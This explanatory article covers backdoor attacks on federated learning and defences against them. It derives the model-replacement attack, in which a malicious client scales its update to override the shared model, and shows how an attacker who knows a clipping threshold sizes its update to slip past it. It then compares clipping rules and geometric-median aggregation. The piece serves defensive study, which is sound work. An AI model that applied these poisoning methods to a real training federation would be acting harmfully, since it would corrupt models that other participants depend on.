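# Geometric-median aggregation and norm-difference clipping as defences against model replacement in federated learning

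## Federated averaging, backdoors and model replacement

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. A central server sends out the current model, each participant trains it further on its own data and sends back the result, and the server combines the results into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method and introduced its standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is good training data for keyboards and photo apps, but much of it is too private to copy to a data centre.

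The server never sees the training data, so it cannot check that a participant trained honestly. One dishonest participant can send back an update large enough to override everyone else's and plant hidden behaviour in the shared model. Two low-overhead defences change how the server combines updates. Norm-difference clipping shrinks any update above a set length before the server averages them, and RFA (Robust Federated Aggregation) replaces the average with an approximate geometric median, which extends the ordinary median to points in many dimensions. Both defences cope much better with one very large malicious update than with small or repeated ones.

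### One round of federated averaging

A participant, or client, may be a device or a whole organisation. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, is an example of the first. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) reports that Google trained a Japanese language model on its older federated system using 6,500 phones in each round, with 3,000 rounds over 38 days and 8.5 million phones contributing in all. As an example of the second, *From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes a large language model trained across three US nuclear-security laboratories.

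The standard algorithm is federated averaging, or FedAvg. One round has four steps:

1. The server picks a random subset of the clients and sends each of them the global model, which is a long vector of parameters $w_t$.
2. Each chosen client $k$ trains that model on its own $n_k$ examples, usually in several passes of stochastic gradient descent (many small steps, each of which reduces the model's error on a batch of data).
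3. The client sends back its update $\Delta_k$, the trained model minus $w_t$.
4. The server averages the updates, weighting each by the client's number of examples, and adds the average to the global model.

Write $S_t$ for the set of chosen clients and $N_t$ for the number of examples they hold between them. The last step, which Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, set out in equivalent form, is then

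$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta \sum_{k\in S_t} \frac{n_k}{N_t}\,\Delta_k$$

The factor $\eta$ is the server learning rate, which sets how far the global model moves along the average. According to *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021), the original algorithm implicitly fixes it at 1, so the new global model is the weighted average of the clients' models. A client can increase its weight $n_k$, and so its influence, by exaggerating the size of its dataset. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, therefore gives every client in a round the same weight.

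McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging the parameters of two neural networks produces a good model. They trained pairs of digit-recognition models, each on its own 600 images. The average had a lower error on the full training set than either model when the two started from the same random parameters, but it was a bad model when they started from different ones. FedAvg depends on this effect, since every client in a round starts from the same $w_t$.

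### Backdoors

A backdoor makes a model behave as an attacker chooses on certain inputs and normally on all others. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) trained an image classifier to label cars with racing stripes as birds, and a word predictor to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". These are semantic backdoors, which respond to unaltered inputs. Other backdoors respond to an artificial trigger, such as a small patch of pixels that the attacker adds to an image when the model is in use.

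Operators can usually detect attacks meant only to make the model worse at everything by watching standard performance measures, according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute. A backdoor leaves those measures almost unchanged, so experimenters report two numbers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of backdoor inputs that the model classifies as the attacker wants; Bagdasaryan and colleagues call it backdoor accuracy. Main-task accuracy is accuracy on ordinary test data. An attacker wants both to be high, while a defender wants to lower the ASR without losing main-task accuracy. The ASR can vary considerably from round to round, so it matters when it is measured. Dao and colleagues average it over the last 30 rounds of an attack and also count how many rounds it stays above 50% after the attack has stopped.

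An attacker who controls a client can poison the data or the model. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training examples but not the training software, so the update is roughly as long as one from ordinary training. In model poisoning, the attacker also controls what the client sends and can submit any vector. Model replacement requires model poisoning because the attacker has to scale the update.

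In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) criticise published attacks for assuming control of up to 25% of clients. For Gboard, with roughly one billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million phones. A realistic attacker on that scale controls only a tiny fraction of clients, so each one must have a large influence on the global model.

### Deriving model replacement

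Averaging dilutes such an attacker's update. If a hundred equally weighted clients take part in a round, one malicious update enters the global model at a hundredth of its size, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that its remaining effect soon fades. They use model replacement to overcome this dilution.

Suppose client 1 is malicious and already has a model $w^*$ that contains the backdoor and performs well on the main task. Its plain update would be $w^* - w_t$. It sends $\beta(w^* - w_t)$ instead, where the boost factor is

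$$\beta = \frac{N_t}{\eta\, n_1}$$

that is, the total sample count of the round divided by the server learning rate times the client's own count. This is exactly the inverse of the factor by which the server will shrink the update. Put it into the FedAvg formula and the two cancel, $w_t$ drops out, and what remains is

$$w_{t+1} = w^* + \eta \sum_{k\neq 1} \frac{n_k}{N_t}\,\Delta_k$$

The new global model is the attacker's model plus the honest clients' contribution to the average. If that contribution is small, the attacker has replaced the global model with their own.

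The literature gives two reasons why the sum of the honest updates should be small. Sun and colleagues assume that the model has nearly converged, so each honest update is short. Bagdasaryan and colleagues allow honest updates to be long, since clients' data differ and each local model may be far from the global one, but near convergence the updates point in different directions and mostly cancel. Which explanation is right doesn't matter to the attacker, but it matters a great deal to a server that judges updates by their length. If honest updates are short, a boosted one stands out. If they are long but cancel, the server has to accept long updates from every client.

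With equal weights and a server learning rate of 1, the boost factor is just the number of clients in the round. For a Gboard round of 6,500 phones it would be 6,500, and for three laboratories it would be 3. A lower server learning rate pushes it up. In the image experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues only ten clients took part in each round, but the server moved the global model only a tenth of the way along their average, so full replacement took a factor of 100. (Their paper writes the learning rate relative to all participants, not those in the round, and its value of 1 corresponds to 0.1 in the formula above.)

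According to *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020), the attack requires a global model close to convergence and near-perfect knowledge of quantities such as the number of users and the size of the datasets. A 10,000-round word-prediction test by Bagdasaryan and colleagues supports the convergence requirement. Backdoors from the very early rounds, when honest updates were large and similar to one another, faded quickly, while those introduced after round 1,000 tended to last. The requirement of near-perfect knowledge looks too strict. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also found that a scaling factor well below the exact value of 100 still gave high backdoor accuracy, and that overshooting did not ruin the main task, so rough knowledge of these quantities seems to be enough. *Receiver-Domain Behavioral Probing for Backdoor-Resilient Federated GPS Spoofing Detection in UAV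 Networks* (2026) likewise models an attacker with a factor of 3, deliberately short of full replacement.

### What the attack achieved against plain averaging

Bagdasaryan and colleagues ran their experiments in 2018 against a server with no defence. The image task used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, divided unevenly among 100 clients. The word-prediction task used the posts of 83,293 Reddit users, each treated as a client, and 100 of them took part in each round.

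One boosted update in one round took backdoor accuracy to almost 100% immediately. It then declined gradually, and main-task accuracy did not suffer. Data poisoning in a single round failed to introduce the backdoor at all. The authors also let attackers act whenever the server happened to pick them, and averaged the results over 100 rounds. On CIFAR-10, boosting with 1% of the clients did as well as data poisoning with 20%. On Reddit, 0.01% of the users, or eight people, were enough for a mean backdoor accuracy of 50%, in a task where ordinary word prediction is right only about 20% of the time. Data poisoning needed 2.5% for a similar effect. (That would be about 2,000 users; the paper's introduction puts the number at 400.)

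In the Reddit experiment, eight of the 83,293 users were attackers and the server selected 100 users per round, so it would pick an attacker about once in 100 rounds. A single boosted update accounted for most of the attack's effect.

However, these conditions favoured the attacker. In the image task, only the attacker's clients held pictures with the backdoor feature, so no honest client trained the model on the correct label for them. The test set for backdoor accuracy consisted of rotated and cropped versions of three held-out photographs. Sun and colleagues let honest clients keep correctly labelled examples of the backdoor inputs in a handwritten-digit task with 3,383 writers. Even without a defence, their attacks grew weaker once the attacker controlled less than 1% of the clients. The basic result still held in the 2025 benchmark by Dao and colleagues, where a boosted attack confined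 to one round reached an ASR of 99.4% on CIFAR-10 and 87.6% on a handwriting dataset under plain FedAvg.

### Ten clients

Suppose a round has ten equally weighted clients and a server learning rate of 1. The nine honest clients send updates of length 1 that sum to zero and are perpendicular to the backdoor direction, which is the direction in parameter space from the current global model to the attacker's model. The tenth client is malicious, and its update points exactly in the backdoor direction. The backdoor works once the global model has moved a distance of 1 in that direction.

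If the malicious update has length 1, like everyone else's, the server divides it by ten, the model moves 0.1, and the backdoor does not work. If the attacker boosts the update to length 10, the model moves 1 and the backdoor works immediately. The formula gives a boost factor of 10 for ten equal clients, and the replacement is exact because the honest updates cancel exactly. However, boosting makes the malicious update ten times as long as any other in the round.

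In real training, honest updates never cancel perfectly, and a backdoor has no sharp threshold at which it switches on. Honest clients with correctly labelled examples of the backdoor inputs would also counteract the backdoor. The right angles in the example exclude this effect.

### How often the attacker takes part

The boosted update of length 10 is a single-shot attack, meaning it is made in only one round. A multi-shot attack repeats over many rounds, usually with updates of ordinary size. In the ten-client example, where nothing undoes earlier steps, a malicious update of length 1 moves the model 0.1 per round, so ten rounds move it a distance of 1, the same as the boosted update. In practice, honest training undoes some of these steps, and NIST notes that most backdoors fade unless the compromised clients take part regularly.

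Experimenters schedule multi-shot attacks in two main ways. Under a fixed frequency, one attacker appears every $f$ rounds. Under random sampling, the server selects clients at random, so the number of attackers varies from round to round. Sun and colleagues matched the average number of attackers per round across the two schedules. With 30 clients per round, their fixed schedule puts one attacker in every round when 3.3% of all clients are malicious, and one in every tenth round when 0.33% are. Random sampling at 3.3% also gives an average of one attacker per round, but more than a third of rounds have none and about a quarter have two or more. The two schedules produced similar results in their tests, though attacks were slightly more effective under the fixed one.

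That similarity does not extend to every attack. Dao and colleagues re-tested one that splits its trigger into pieces and gives each piece to a different client. Its inventors had assumed that all the attackers take part together at regular intervals. When the server instead selected them at random, the attack did considerably worse than one with an undivided trigger of the same size. An ASR therefore means little unless the attackers' participation schedule is known, and a difference in schedule alone can make a comparison between two papers misleading.

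The total distance a malicious client moves the model along the backdoor direction is the sum of its gains in each round it joins, minus whatever honest training reverses in between. A defender therefore has to consider both how large one update can be and how often such updates arrive. Limiting the influence of each update addresses only the size.

Which question is more pressing depends on the system. The Gboard run had 6,500 places in each of 3,000 rounds. These 19.5 million places were shared among 8.5 million phones, so each phone took part a little more than twice on average. An attacker with one compromised phone would get about two chances and need an enormous boost, while a patient attack with updates of normal size would need a great many phones. If three laboratories train a model together and each joins every round, a dishonest one needs a boost of only 3, or repeated updates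 without a boost. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely to be a major risk in such federations, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software.

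## How norm-difference clipping works

The boosted update in the ten-client example was ten times as long as any other in its round. Norm-difference clipping takes that extra length away: before averaging, the server measures every update and shortens any that exceeds a threshold $M$. (The norm of a vector is its length, and the difference is the one between a client's trained model and the global model it started from.)

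### The rule

Length here means Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The server divides each update by either 1 or the ratio of its length to $M$, whichever is larger, and then averages as in FedAvg:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta \sum_{k\in S_t} \frac{n_k}{N_t}\,\frac{\Delta_k}{\max\left(1,\ \|\Delta_k\|/M\right)}$$

If an update's length is at most $M$, the divisor is 1 and the update enters the average unchanged. If it is longer, the divisor is the ratio of its length to $M$, so the clipped update has length $M$. The direction stays the same because the server divides every entry by the same number. With $M = 1.5$, a two-parameter update of (6, 8), which has length 10, becomes (0.9, 1.2). A clipped malicious update still points towards the backdoor, but it moves the global model less. However, the server can apply the rule without knowing which clients are malicious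 or what the backdoor is.

Sun and colleagues print the formula as a sum of clipped updates, without dividing by the number of clients. Their experiments had 30 clients per round, so the formula as printed would move the model 30 times too far. They evidently meant to divide, since their formula for undefended averaging includes the division and their arithmetic about thresholds depends on it.

Clipping limits the length of an update but not its weight $n_k/N_t$, so a client could still gain influence by exaggerating the size of its dataset. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) therefore use equal weights in *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning*, as Dao and colleagues do.

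In the ten-client example with $M = 1.5$, the server divides the boosted update by 10/1.5, or about 6.7, which cuts its length from 10 to 1.5. Averaging then divides it by ten, so the model moves 0.15 in the backdoor direction instead of 1, and the backdoor does not work. Honest updates of length 1 pass unchanged, as does a malicious update of the same length, which still moves the model 0.1. Boosting now multiplies the attacker's effect by 1.5 instead of 10, but the attacker can send another update in a later round.

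### Clipping or rejecting

A server could also reject updates that exceed the threshold instead of clipping them. In the example, rejection would be the better defence against an attacker who does not know the threshold, because a rejected update does not move the model, while a clipped one moves it by 0.15. Sun and colleagues start from rejection and mention that a server could choose the threshold at random.

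Sun and colleagues want to test a strong attacker, so they assume that the attacker knows the threshold $M$, which is 1.5 in this example. If the server rejects updates longer than $M$, the attacker sends one of length 1.5, because a longer one would be wasted. The server accepts it, and the model moves 0.15. If the server clips instead, the attacker still gains nothing by exceeding $M$, because the server shortens the update to 1.5 and the model again moves 0.15. They therefore treat the two rules as equivalent.

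Clipping and rejection affect honest clients differently. A client with unusual data may well produce an update longer than $M$. Rejection discards the whole update, while clipping keeps its direction and shortens it to $M$. If the attacker knows the threshold, clipping gives the same protection as rejection and loses less of what honest clients learned.

### The handwriting test

In 2019, Sun and colleagues provided the first substantial evidence that clipping can defend against backdoors. They trained a small neural network to read handwritten digits from the EMNIST dataset, using about 100 images from each of 3,383 writers. In each round, the server picked 30 writers, and each writer's client trained for five passes over that writer's images. The server learning rate was 1.

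The experimenters built a backdoor by labelling certain writers' 7s as 1s. The attack did not require the model to misread other writers' 7s. People write the digit differently, so the paper counts each selected writer as a separate backdoor task, and 30 tasks amount to about 300 images.

The experimenters tested clipping thresholds of 3, 5 and 10 with one attacker taking part in every round, which corresponds to control of 3.3% of the users, or about 110 people. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2, so all three thresholds leave the great majority of honest updates unchanged.

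With 30 clients per round, full replacement requires a boost factor of about 30. The boosted update must stay within the bound $M$, so its norm before boosting can be at most $M/30$, which is 0.1 for a bound of 3, 0.17 for 5 and 0.33 for 10. Under the tightest bound, an attacker must find a model with a working backdoor within 0.1 of the current global model, while an honest client's update can have a norm of up to 2 without being unusual. Averaging cancels the boost, so the attacker can move the global model by at most 0.1 in that round.

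A bound of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on main-task accuracy. Bounds of 5 and 10 did not stop it without further measures, such as the small amount of added noise that was also tested. The useful threshold was about one and a half times the length that most honest updates stayed under, the same proportion as in the ten-client example.

This result depends partly on the choice of backdoor. Honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted 7s, and with a bound of 3, the attacker's shift of 0.1 per round was apparently too small to overcome the correction from training on them. The same bound might fail against a backdoor that honest data do not correct, and Wang and colleagues designed the rare-input backdoors in *Attack of the Tails* to exploit this weakness.

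In other respects the set-up favoured the attacker, who knew $M$, had training data from the true distribution and took part in every round. Sun and colleagues suggest that an attacker might still do better by designing the worst update of length $M$ directly, instead of training a nearby model and boosting it.

The outcome also depends on how many users the attackers control. In a test with 30 backdoor tasks and a bound of 10, attackers who controlled 0.33% of users, or about 11 people, did much worse than attackers who controlled 3.3%. The same was true without a bound. A loose bound that fails against a constant attacker may therefore look adequate against an occasional one, when the attack fails mostly because the attacker rarely participates.

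The paper also reports tests with 10 to 50 target writers, again with a bound of 10. The backdoor was harder to insert when it covered more writers. The paper's explanation is that a model of fixed size has to fit more exceptions without losing accuracy on the main task, and that honest clients hold more examples that contradict the backdoor. Clipping probably adds to the difficulty, because the attacker has to fit all those exceptions with an update of the same limited size. A threshold that stops a backdoor covering many writers may therefore fail to stop one that covers only a few.

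### Choosing the threshold

Sun and colleagues give no method for choosing $M$. If it is too high, the attacker can still boost its update, and if it is too low, the server shortens honest updates and training slows. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) measured both problems in *RoFL*, which presents a system for enforcing such bounds on encrypted updates. They used the same digit task, with 3,383 clients and 30 per round, and a CIFAR-10 task, with 100 clients and 40 per round. One attacker took part in every round and tried to insert a backdoor on common kinds of input.

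Without a bound, the attacker kept backdoor accuracy above 95% on the digits and above 80% on CIFAR-10. On the digits, a bound of 1 prevented the backdoor while hardly affecting the main task, but a bound of 10 was too loose and a bound of 0.1 slowed training unnecessarily. On CIFAR-10, a bound of 5 worked equally well, but 30 was too loose and 1 slowed training unnecessarily.

Thresholds do not carry over well even between experiments on the same data. When Lycklama and colleagues let the bound follow the typical update length on the digit task, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.86. Sun and colleagues succeeded with a bound of 3, at least three times as large, on digits from the same number of writers. The two teams used different networks and training settings, which affect how much a client's model changes during training. In *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping* (Andrew, Thakkar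 and colleagues, 2019), update lengths ranged from 0.22 to 135 across six tasks.

Honest updates usually get shorter as the model converges, so a fixed bound $M$ that fits the early rounds gives an attacker more relative influence later. A schedule can lower $M$ over time to counter this. Andrew and colleagues cite earlier work in which lowering the threshold after an initial phase made a language model more accurate, but they note that it is hard to predict how the lengths will change. Letting the threshold follow the observed lengths is easier.

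Their own method tracks a quantile, such as the median, the length that half of the updates exceed. Each client reports one bit, which tells the server whether its update was within the current threshold $C$. If $\bar b$ is the fraction of updates within the threshold and $\gamma$ is the desired fraction, the server sets

$$C \leftarrow C\cdot\exp\left(-\eta_C\,(\bar b-\gamma)\right)$$

The threshold $C$ rises when too many updates exceed it, because $\bar b$ is then below $\gamma$, and falls when too few do. The experiments use a step size $\eta_C$ of 0.2. At that step size, if the server targets the median update norm but starts with $C$ so low that it clips every update, $C$ grows tenfold in about 25 rounds.

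Andrew and colleagues developed this rule for differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what a model can reveal about any one person, which requires clipping before the server adds noise. On five of their six tasks, clipping to the median did as well as the best fixed threshold chosen with hindsight. On the sixth, predicting tags for Stack Overflow posts, it scored 51.5, while the best fixed threshold scored 56.1. They did not test the rule against attackers, but a few attackers should move the threshold only slightly. If one client in 30 always claims that its update was too long, the threshold settles at about the 52nd percentile of honest lengths instead of the 50th.

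Google has used this method to find a threshold and then frozen it. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes a British English model trained with 6,500 phones per round. Its estimated median settled, so the engineers could fix the threshold at 5. Letting the threshold keep adapting was riskier, and a German model trained that way made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds. The paper links such failures to large noise at the start of training, so the risk comes from combining adaptation with noise and may not affect a server that only clips.

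For defence against backdoors, Lycklama and colleagues prefer a bound of 1.5 times the median update length. They argue that using the median itself would discard half of the updates and slow training drastically. However, clipping at the median shortens half the updates without discarding them, and Andrew and colleagues got good results with it. They also searched for a higher server learning rate to make up for the lost length. This is risky when clipping is meant to provide security, because a higher learning rate enlarges the malicious contribution by the same factor as the honest ones.

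### Adaptive thresholds since 2024

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, prove that clipping at a fixed threshold can make a robust rule for combining updates lose its robustness. ("Byzantine" participants are those that may send anything.) They call a rule robust if its error is at most a constant times the spread of the honest vectors around their mean. Suppose all honest clients send the same vector, and it is longer than the threshold. The spread is zero, so a robust rule must return that vector exactly. But clipping has already shortened it, so the error is above zero and therefore larger than any constant times the spread.

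Adaptive Robust Clipping, an alternative to a fixed threshold, needs only an estimate $f$ of how many of the $n$ clients are malicious. The server shortens the $k$ longest vectors to the length of the next longest, where $k$ is $2(f/n)(n-f)$ rounded down, then combines all the vectors with a robust rule instead of a plain average. For ten clients and one attacker, $k$ is 1. In a test with ten honest and three malicious participants with extremely different data, a fixed threshold of 2 helped against one attack and failed completely against another, while the adaptive version helped against both. Both attacks aimed to ruin the model's accuracy, not to plant a backdoor.

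In the defence proposed by Zhang and colleagues, the server first filters out suspicious updates, then shrinks any remaining update longer than the median length to the length of the shortest update in the round. They reason that a malicious update cut only to the median would still be longer than many honest ones.

The original ten-client example cannot separate these rules well, because all its honest updates have the same length. Suppose instead that the nine honest lengths are 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1.8, and that the attacker again sends an update of length 10. If the server uses each rule on its own, followed by a plain average, the results are:

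| Rule | Malicious length after clipping | Movement towards the backdoor | Honest updates shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 2 |
| 1.5 times the median (Lycklama and colleagues) | 1.65 | 0.165 | 1 |
| Median (Andrew and colleagues, once settled) | 1.1 | 0.11 | 4 |
| Next longest update (Allouah and colleagues, $f=1$) | 1.8 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Above the median, cut to the shortest (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.2 | 0.02 | 4 |

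All the rules remove most of the boost, and they differ mainly in how they treat honest clients with long updates. The last rule's very low figure would not hold against an attacker who knew the rule, because an update of length 1, the median in that case, would pass unchanged and move the model by 0.1. The rule also depends on the length of the shortest update. A single client can send an update with a length close to zero, and the server would then shrink the longer half of the honest updates to almost nothing.

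Recent papers often set the clipping threshold directly to the median update length. *SABRE-FL* (2025) does this when it runs the defence of Sun and colleagues as a comparison, and *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) describes FLAME, a defence that discards suspicious updates, clips the rest to the median and adds noise. *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (2026) uses the median length from one round as the threshold for the next. "Norm clipping" in a results table can therefore refer to different thresholds.

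*An Adaptive Gradient Clipping and Noise Injection Mechanism* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each layer of the network as well as for each round. On a regression task, this method fit the data as well as fixed thresholds did, with a privacy budget of about 0.1 instead of 0.4 (a smaller budget means stronger privacy). The paper does not measure resistance to backdoors, but per-layer thresholds might help there too, because a single threshold lets an attacker put the entire permitted change into one layer.

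Any threshold based on the lengths in a round depends on most of that round's clients being honest. Random selection can give attackers a majority in a round even when they are a minority overall. If a fifth of a large population is malicious and the server picks ten clients per round, attackers will outnumber honest clients in about one round in 160, and can then choose the median length. A threshold taken from the previous round only delays the damage, whereas the gradual rule of Andrew and colleagues limits it, because one bad round can raise the threshold by at most about 11%.

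A clipping threshold that attackers cannot inflate is valuable in rounds where they hold a majority. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) tests attackers who use such rounds to push the model back to its starting point. Training converged with clipping, but without it stayed stuck at the start under every robust aggregation rule tested. According to the thesis, other attacks might hurt a method with clipping more than one without it.

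Changing the threshold also changes clients' later updates, because the clients then train from a different global model. Dao and colleagues allow for this in their benchmark. On CIFAR-10, they take a model trained with plain averaging and train it for 300 more rounds under the defence before any attack begins.

### Clipping around a moving reference point

Norm-difference clipping measures the length of each update from the current global model. This works poorly when honest updates are long but similar. Suppose each one contains the same step of length 5 plus an individual deviation of length 1. The threshold has to be a little above 5 to leave them unclipped, so an attacker can submit an update of length 5 devoted entirely to the backdoor.

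Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, propose centred clipping, which measures from a reference point $v$ that moves with training. If $x_i$ is the vector that client $i$ sends and $n$ is the number of clients, the server computes

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - v)\,\min\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\|x_i - v\|}\right)$$

The starting value of $v$ is the previous round's aggregate, and $\tau$ is the clipping radius. The server takes each client's deviation from $v$, shortens it to length $\tau$ if it is longer, and adds the average deviation to $v$. It can repeat the calculation from the new point, but one pass is usually enough. If $v$ is zero, one pass is the same as ordinary clipping with $M = \tau$ and equal weights. In the example with the shared step of 5, a good reference point already includes that step, so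 a radius of 1.5 leaves every honest deviation unclipped and limits the attacker to a deviation of 1.5 instead of 5.

The method works best with worker momentum, in which each client sends a running average of its recent gradients. Averaging partly cancels the random noise in the honest clients' vectors, so these vectors lie closer together and the server can use a smaller radius. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 participants, usually five of them malicious, centred clipping with momentum gave the best results in almost every case. Momentum is better suited to a small federation whose members take part regularly, because a phone that takes part only about twice in a training run, as in the Gboard example, has almost no history to average.

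Karimireddy and colleagues prove a bound on the error when at most 10% of participants are malicious. The bound shows how the error grows with the number of attackers, but it contains a constant of 4,000, so it is of little use for estimating the error's actual size. They also found that accuracy was stable with clipping radii of 0.1, 10 and 1,000. A radius of 1,000 probably clips very little, so the attacks in that test cannot have depended much on long vectors. Those attacks targeted general accuracy, and Karimireddy and colleagues treat backdoors as a separate problem. The radius would matter a great deal against a boosted update.

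Heterogeneous data also bias centred clipping towards the majority. The honest clients whose data differ most from the rest have the largest deviations, so the server clips them first. To reduce this bias, *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces clipping with a penalty that grows with the square of a vector's distance up to a cut-off and then stays flat. A vector beyond the cut-off has no influence on the result, whereas under clipping it would have the maximum permitted influence. This is close to a return to rejecting distant vectors, with a cut-off that the server estimates from the spread of the vectors. The method was more robust than the competing rules on two sets of small greyscale images and on CIFAR-10.

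## How RFA computes a geometric median

Clipping limits the length of each update, but the server still averages the clipped updates. RFA, from Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui's *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2022), instead sets the new global model to an approximate geometric median of the clients' models and keeps the rest of FedAvg unchanged.

### The mean and two kinds of median

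Write $x_k$ for the vector that client $k$ sends and $\alpha_k$ for its weight, which is its share of the round's training examples, so that the weights sum to 1. The geometric median is the point $v$ that minimises the weighted sum of distances

$$g(v) = \sum_k \alpha_k\,\|v - x_k\|$$

The geometric median minimises the sum of distances to the points, while the mean minimises the sum of squared distances. Squaring gives distant points more weight, so a single point can move the mean anywhere if it is far enough away. In one dimension, the geometric median is the ordinary median. In two, it is the best place to build a warehouse if the total distance to its customers should be as small as possible, a problem mathematicians have studied since the 1600s.

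A simpler extension, the coordinate-wise median, takes the ordinary median of each parameter separately. To compare the three, suppose four equally weighted clients each send a vector of two parameters. Three honest clients send (0, 0), (0, 6) and (3, 0). The fourth is malicious and sends either (20, 20) or (200, 200).

| Rule | Honest clients only | Malicious vector at (20, 20) | Malicious vector at (200, 200) |
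|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1, 2) | (5.75, 6.5) | (50.75, 51.5) |
| Coordinate-wise median | (0, 0) | (1.5, 3) | (1.5, 3) |
| Geometric median | (0.91, 0.76) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |

Moving the malicious vector ten times further out shifts the mean but changes neither median. When four points of equal weight form a convex quadrilateral, their geometric median is the point where the diagonals cross. The malicious vector lies on the diagonal through (0, 0), so moving it further along that line leaves the crossing at (2, 2). The attacker still has some influence, since the geometric median of the honest vectors alone is about 1.6 from that point.

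The coordinate-wise median is equally stable here, but it depends on the choice of axes and, unlike the geometric median, may not be a weighted average of the clients' vectors. For example, if three clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), while the geometric median is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which is also the mean.

### Why a distant vector pulls no harder

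At the mean, the weighted differences $\alpha_k(x_k - v)$ add up to zero. Each client pulls on the mean like a spring, harder the further away it is. At the geometric median, the differences first shrink or stretch to length 1:

$$\sum_k \alpha_k\,\frac{x_k - v}{\|x_k - v\|} = 0$$

Each fraction is a unit vector that points from the median towards one client's vector, so client $k$ pulls with strength $\alpha_k$ however far away its vector is. In the example, the pulls from (2, 2) towards (0, 0) and (20, 20) are equal and opposite, and so are the pulls towards (0, 6) and (3, 0). If the malicious vector were at (200, 200) instead of (20, 20), it would lie in the same direction from (2, 2), and the pulls would still balance there.

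An attacker can still choose the direction of its pull. Under the truncated penalty described at the end of the previous section, the pull drops to zero for distant vectors, whereas here it never does, so even an extremely distant vector keeps its full share of influence.

The balance equation is undefined when the median coincides with a client's vector, because the distance in the denominator is zero. In that case, the combined pull of the other clients is no stronger than the weight at that point. So if clients with more than half of the weight send the same vector, the median is exactly that vector. This protects an honest majority that agrees, but it also means that an honest minority has no effect on the result. For example, if six of ten equally weighted honest clients send one vector and four send another, the median is the vector sent by the six.

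### The smoothed Weiszfeld algorithm

There is no general formula for the geometric median, but the balance equation suggests a way to approach it. Solving for $v$ gives a weighted average of the clients' vectors in which client $k$ has weight $\alpha_k/\|x_k - v\|$. These weights depend on $v$, which is the unknown. In 1937, Endre Weiszfeld published the natural way round this, which is to guess $v$, compute the weights, take the average and use it as the next guess. RFA uses a slightly modified version:

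1. Start from a guess $v$.
2. Give each client the weight $\beta_k = \alpha_k / \max(\nu, \|v - x_k\|)$, where $\nu$ is a small positive number.
3. Replace $v$ with the weighted average $\sum_k \beta_k x_k / \sum_k \beta_k$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

In RFA, the clients compute their own weights, so that the server can work with encrypted sums.

The number $\nu$ prevents division by zero. Weiszfeld's original version is numerically unstable because a guess may land extremely close to some client's vector, as Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) point out in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Machine Learning via Over-the-Air Computation*, which adapts the method to wireless networks. With $\nu$, client $k$'s weight cannot exceed $\alpha_k/\nu$. Pillutla and colleagues set $\nu$ to 0.000001, so it matters only when a guess almost coincides with a client's vector. Adding $\nu$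 means the algorithm minimises a slightly smoothed version of the sum of distances, which differs from the true sum by at most $\nu/2$.

### Two passes by hand

Take the four vectors from the example, with the malicious one at (20, 20), and start from their mean, (5.75, 6.5).

| Client's vector | Distance, first pass | Share of weight | Distance, second pass | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
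| (0, 0) | 8.68 | 24.0% | 5.23 | 25.3% |
| (0, 6) | 5.77 | 36.0% | 3.46 | 38.2% |
| (3, 0) | 7.06 | 29.4% | 4.28 | 30.9% |
| (20, 20) | 19.63 | 10.6% | 23.15 | 5.7% |

Under plain averaging, the malicious client has 25% of the weight. The first pass cuts its share to 10.6% and moves the guess to (3.00, 4.28). The guess is now closer to the honest vectors and further from the malicious one, so the second pass cuts the malicious client's share to 5.7% and moves the guess to (2.07, 3.43). A third pass moves the guess to (1.90, 3.02).

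The exact median is (2, 2), so the guess is still about 1 away from it after three passes. But the sum of distances, which the algorithm minimises, is already close to its minimum of 35.0. It starts at 41.1 and falls to 36.1, 35.3 and then 35.1.

The smoothed sum never increases from one pass to the next. Each pass minimises an upper bound on it, which is a weighted sum of squared distances plus a constant. The bound equals the smoothed sum at the current guess, so moving to a point that lowers the bound also lowers the smoothed sum.

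### Why three passes

When updates are encrypted, each pass needs another exchange between the server and all the clients in the round, so three passes require about three times as much communication as FedAvg. Pillutla and colleagues found that three to five passes approximated the geometric median well, and used three in their experiments. More passes helped when many clients were corrupted, but training progressed faster per exchange with fewer passes when almost no clients were corrupted.

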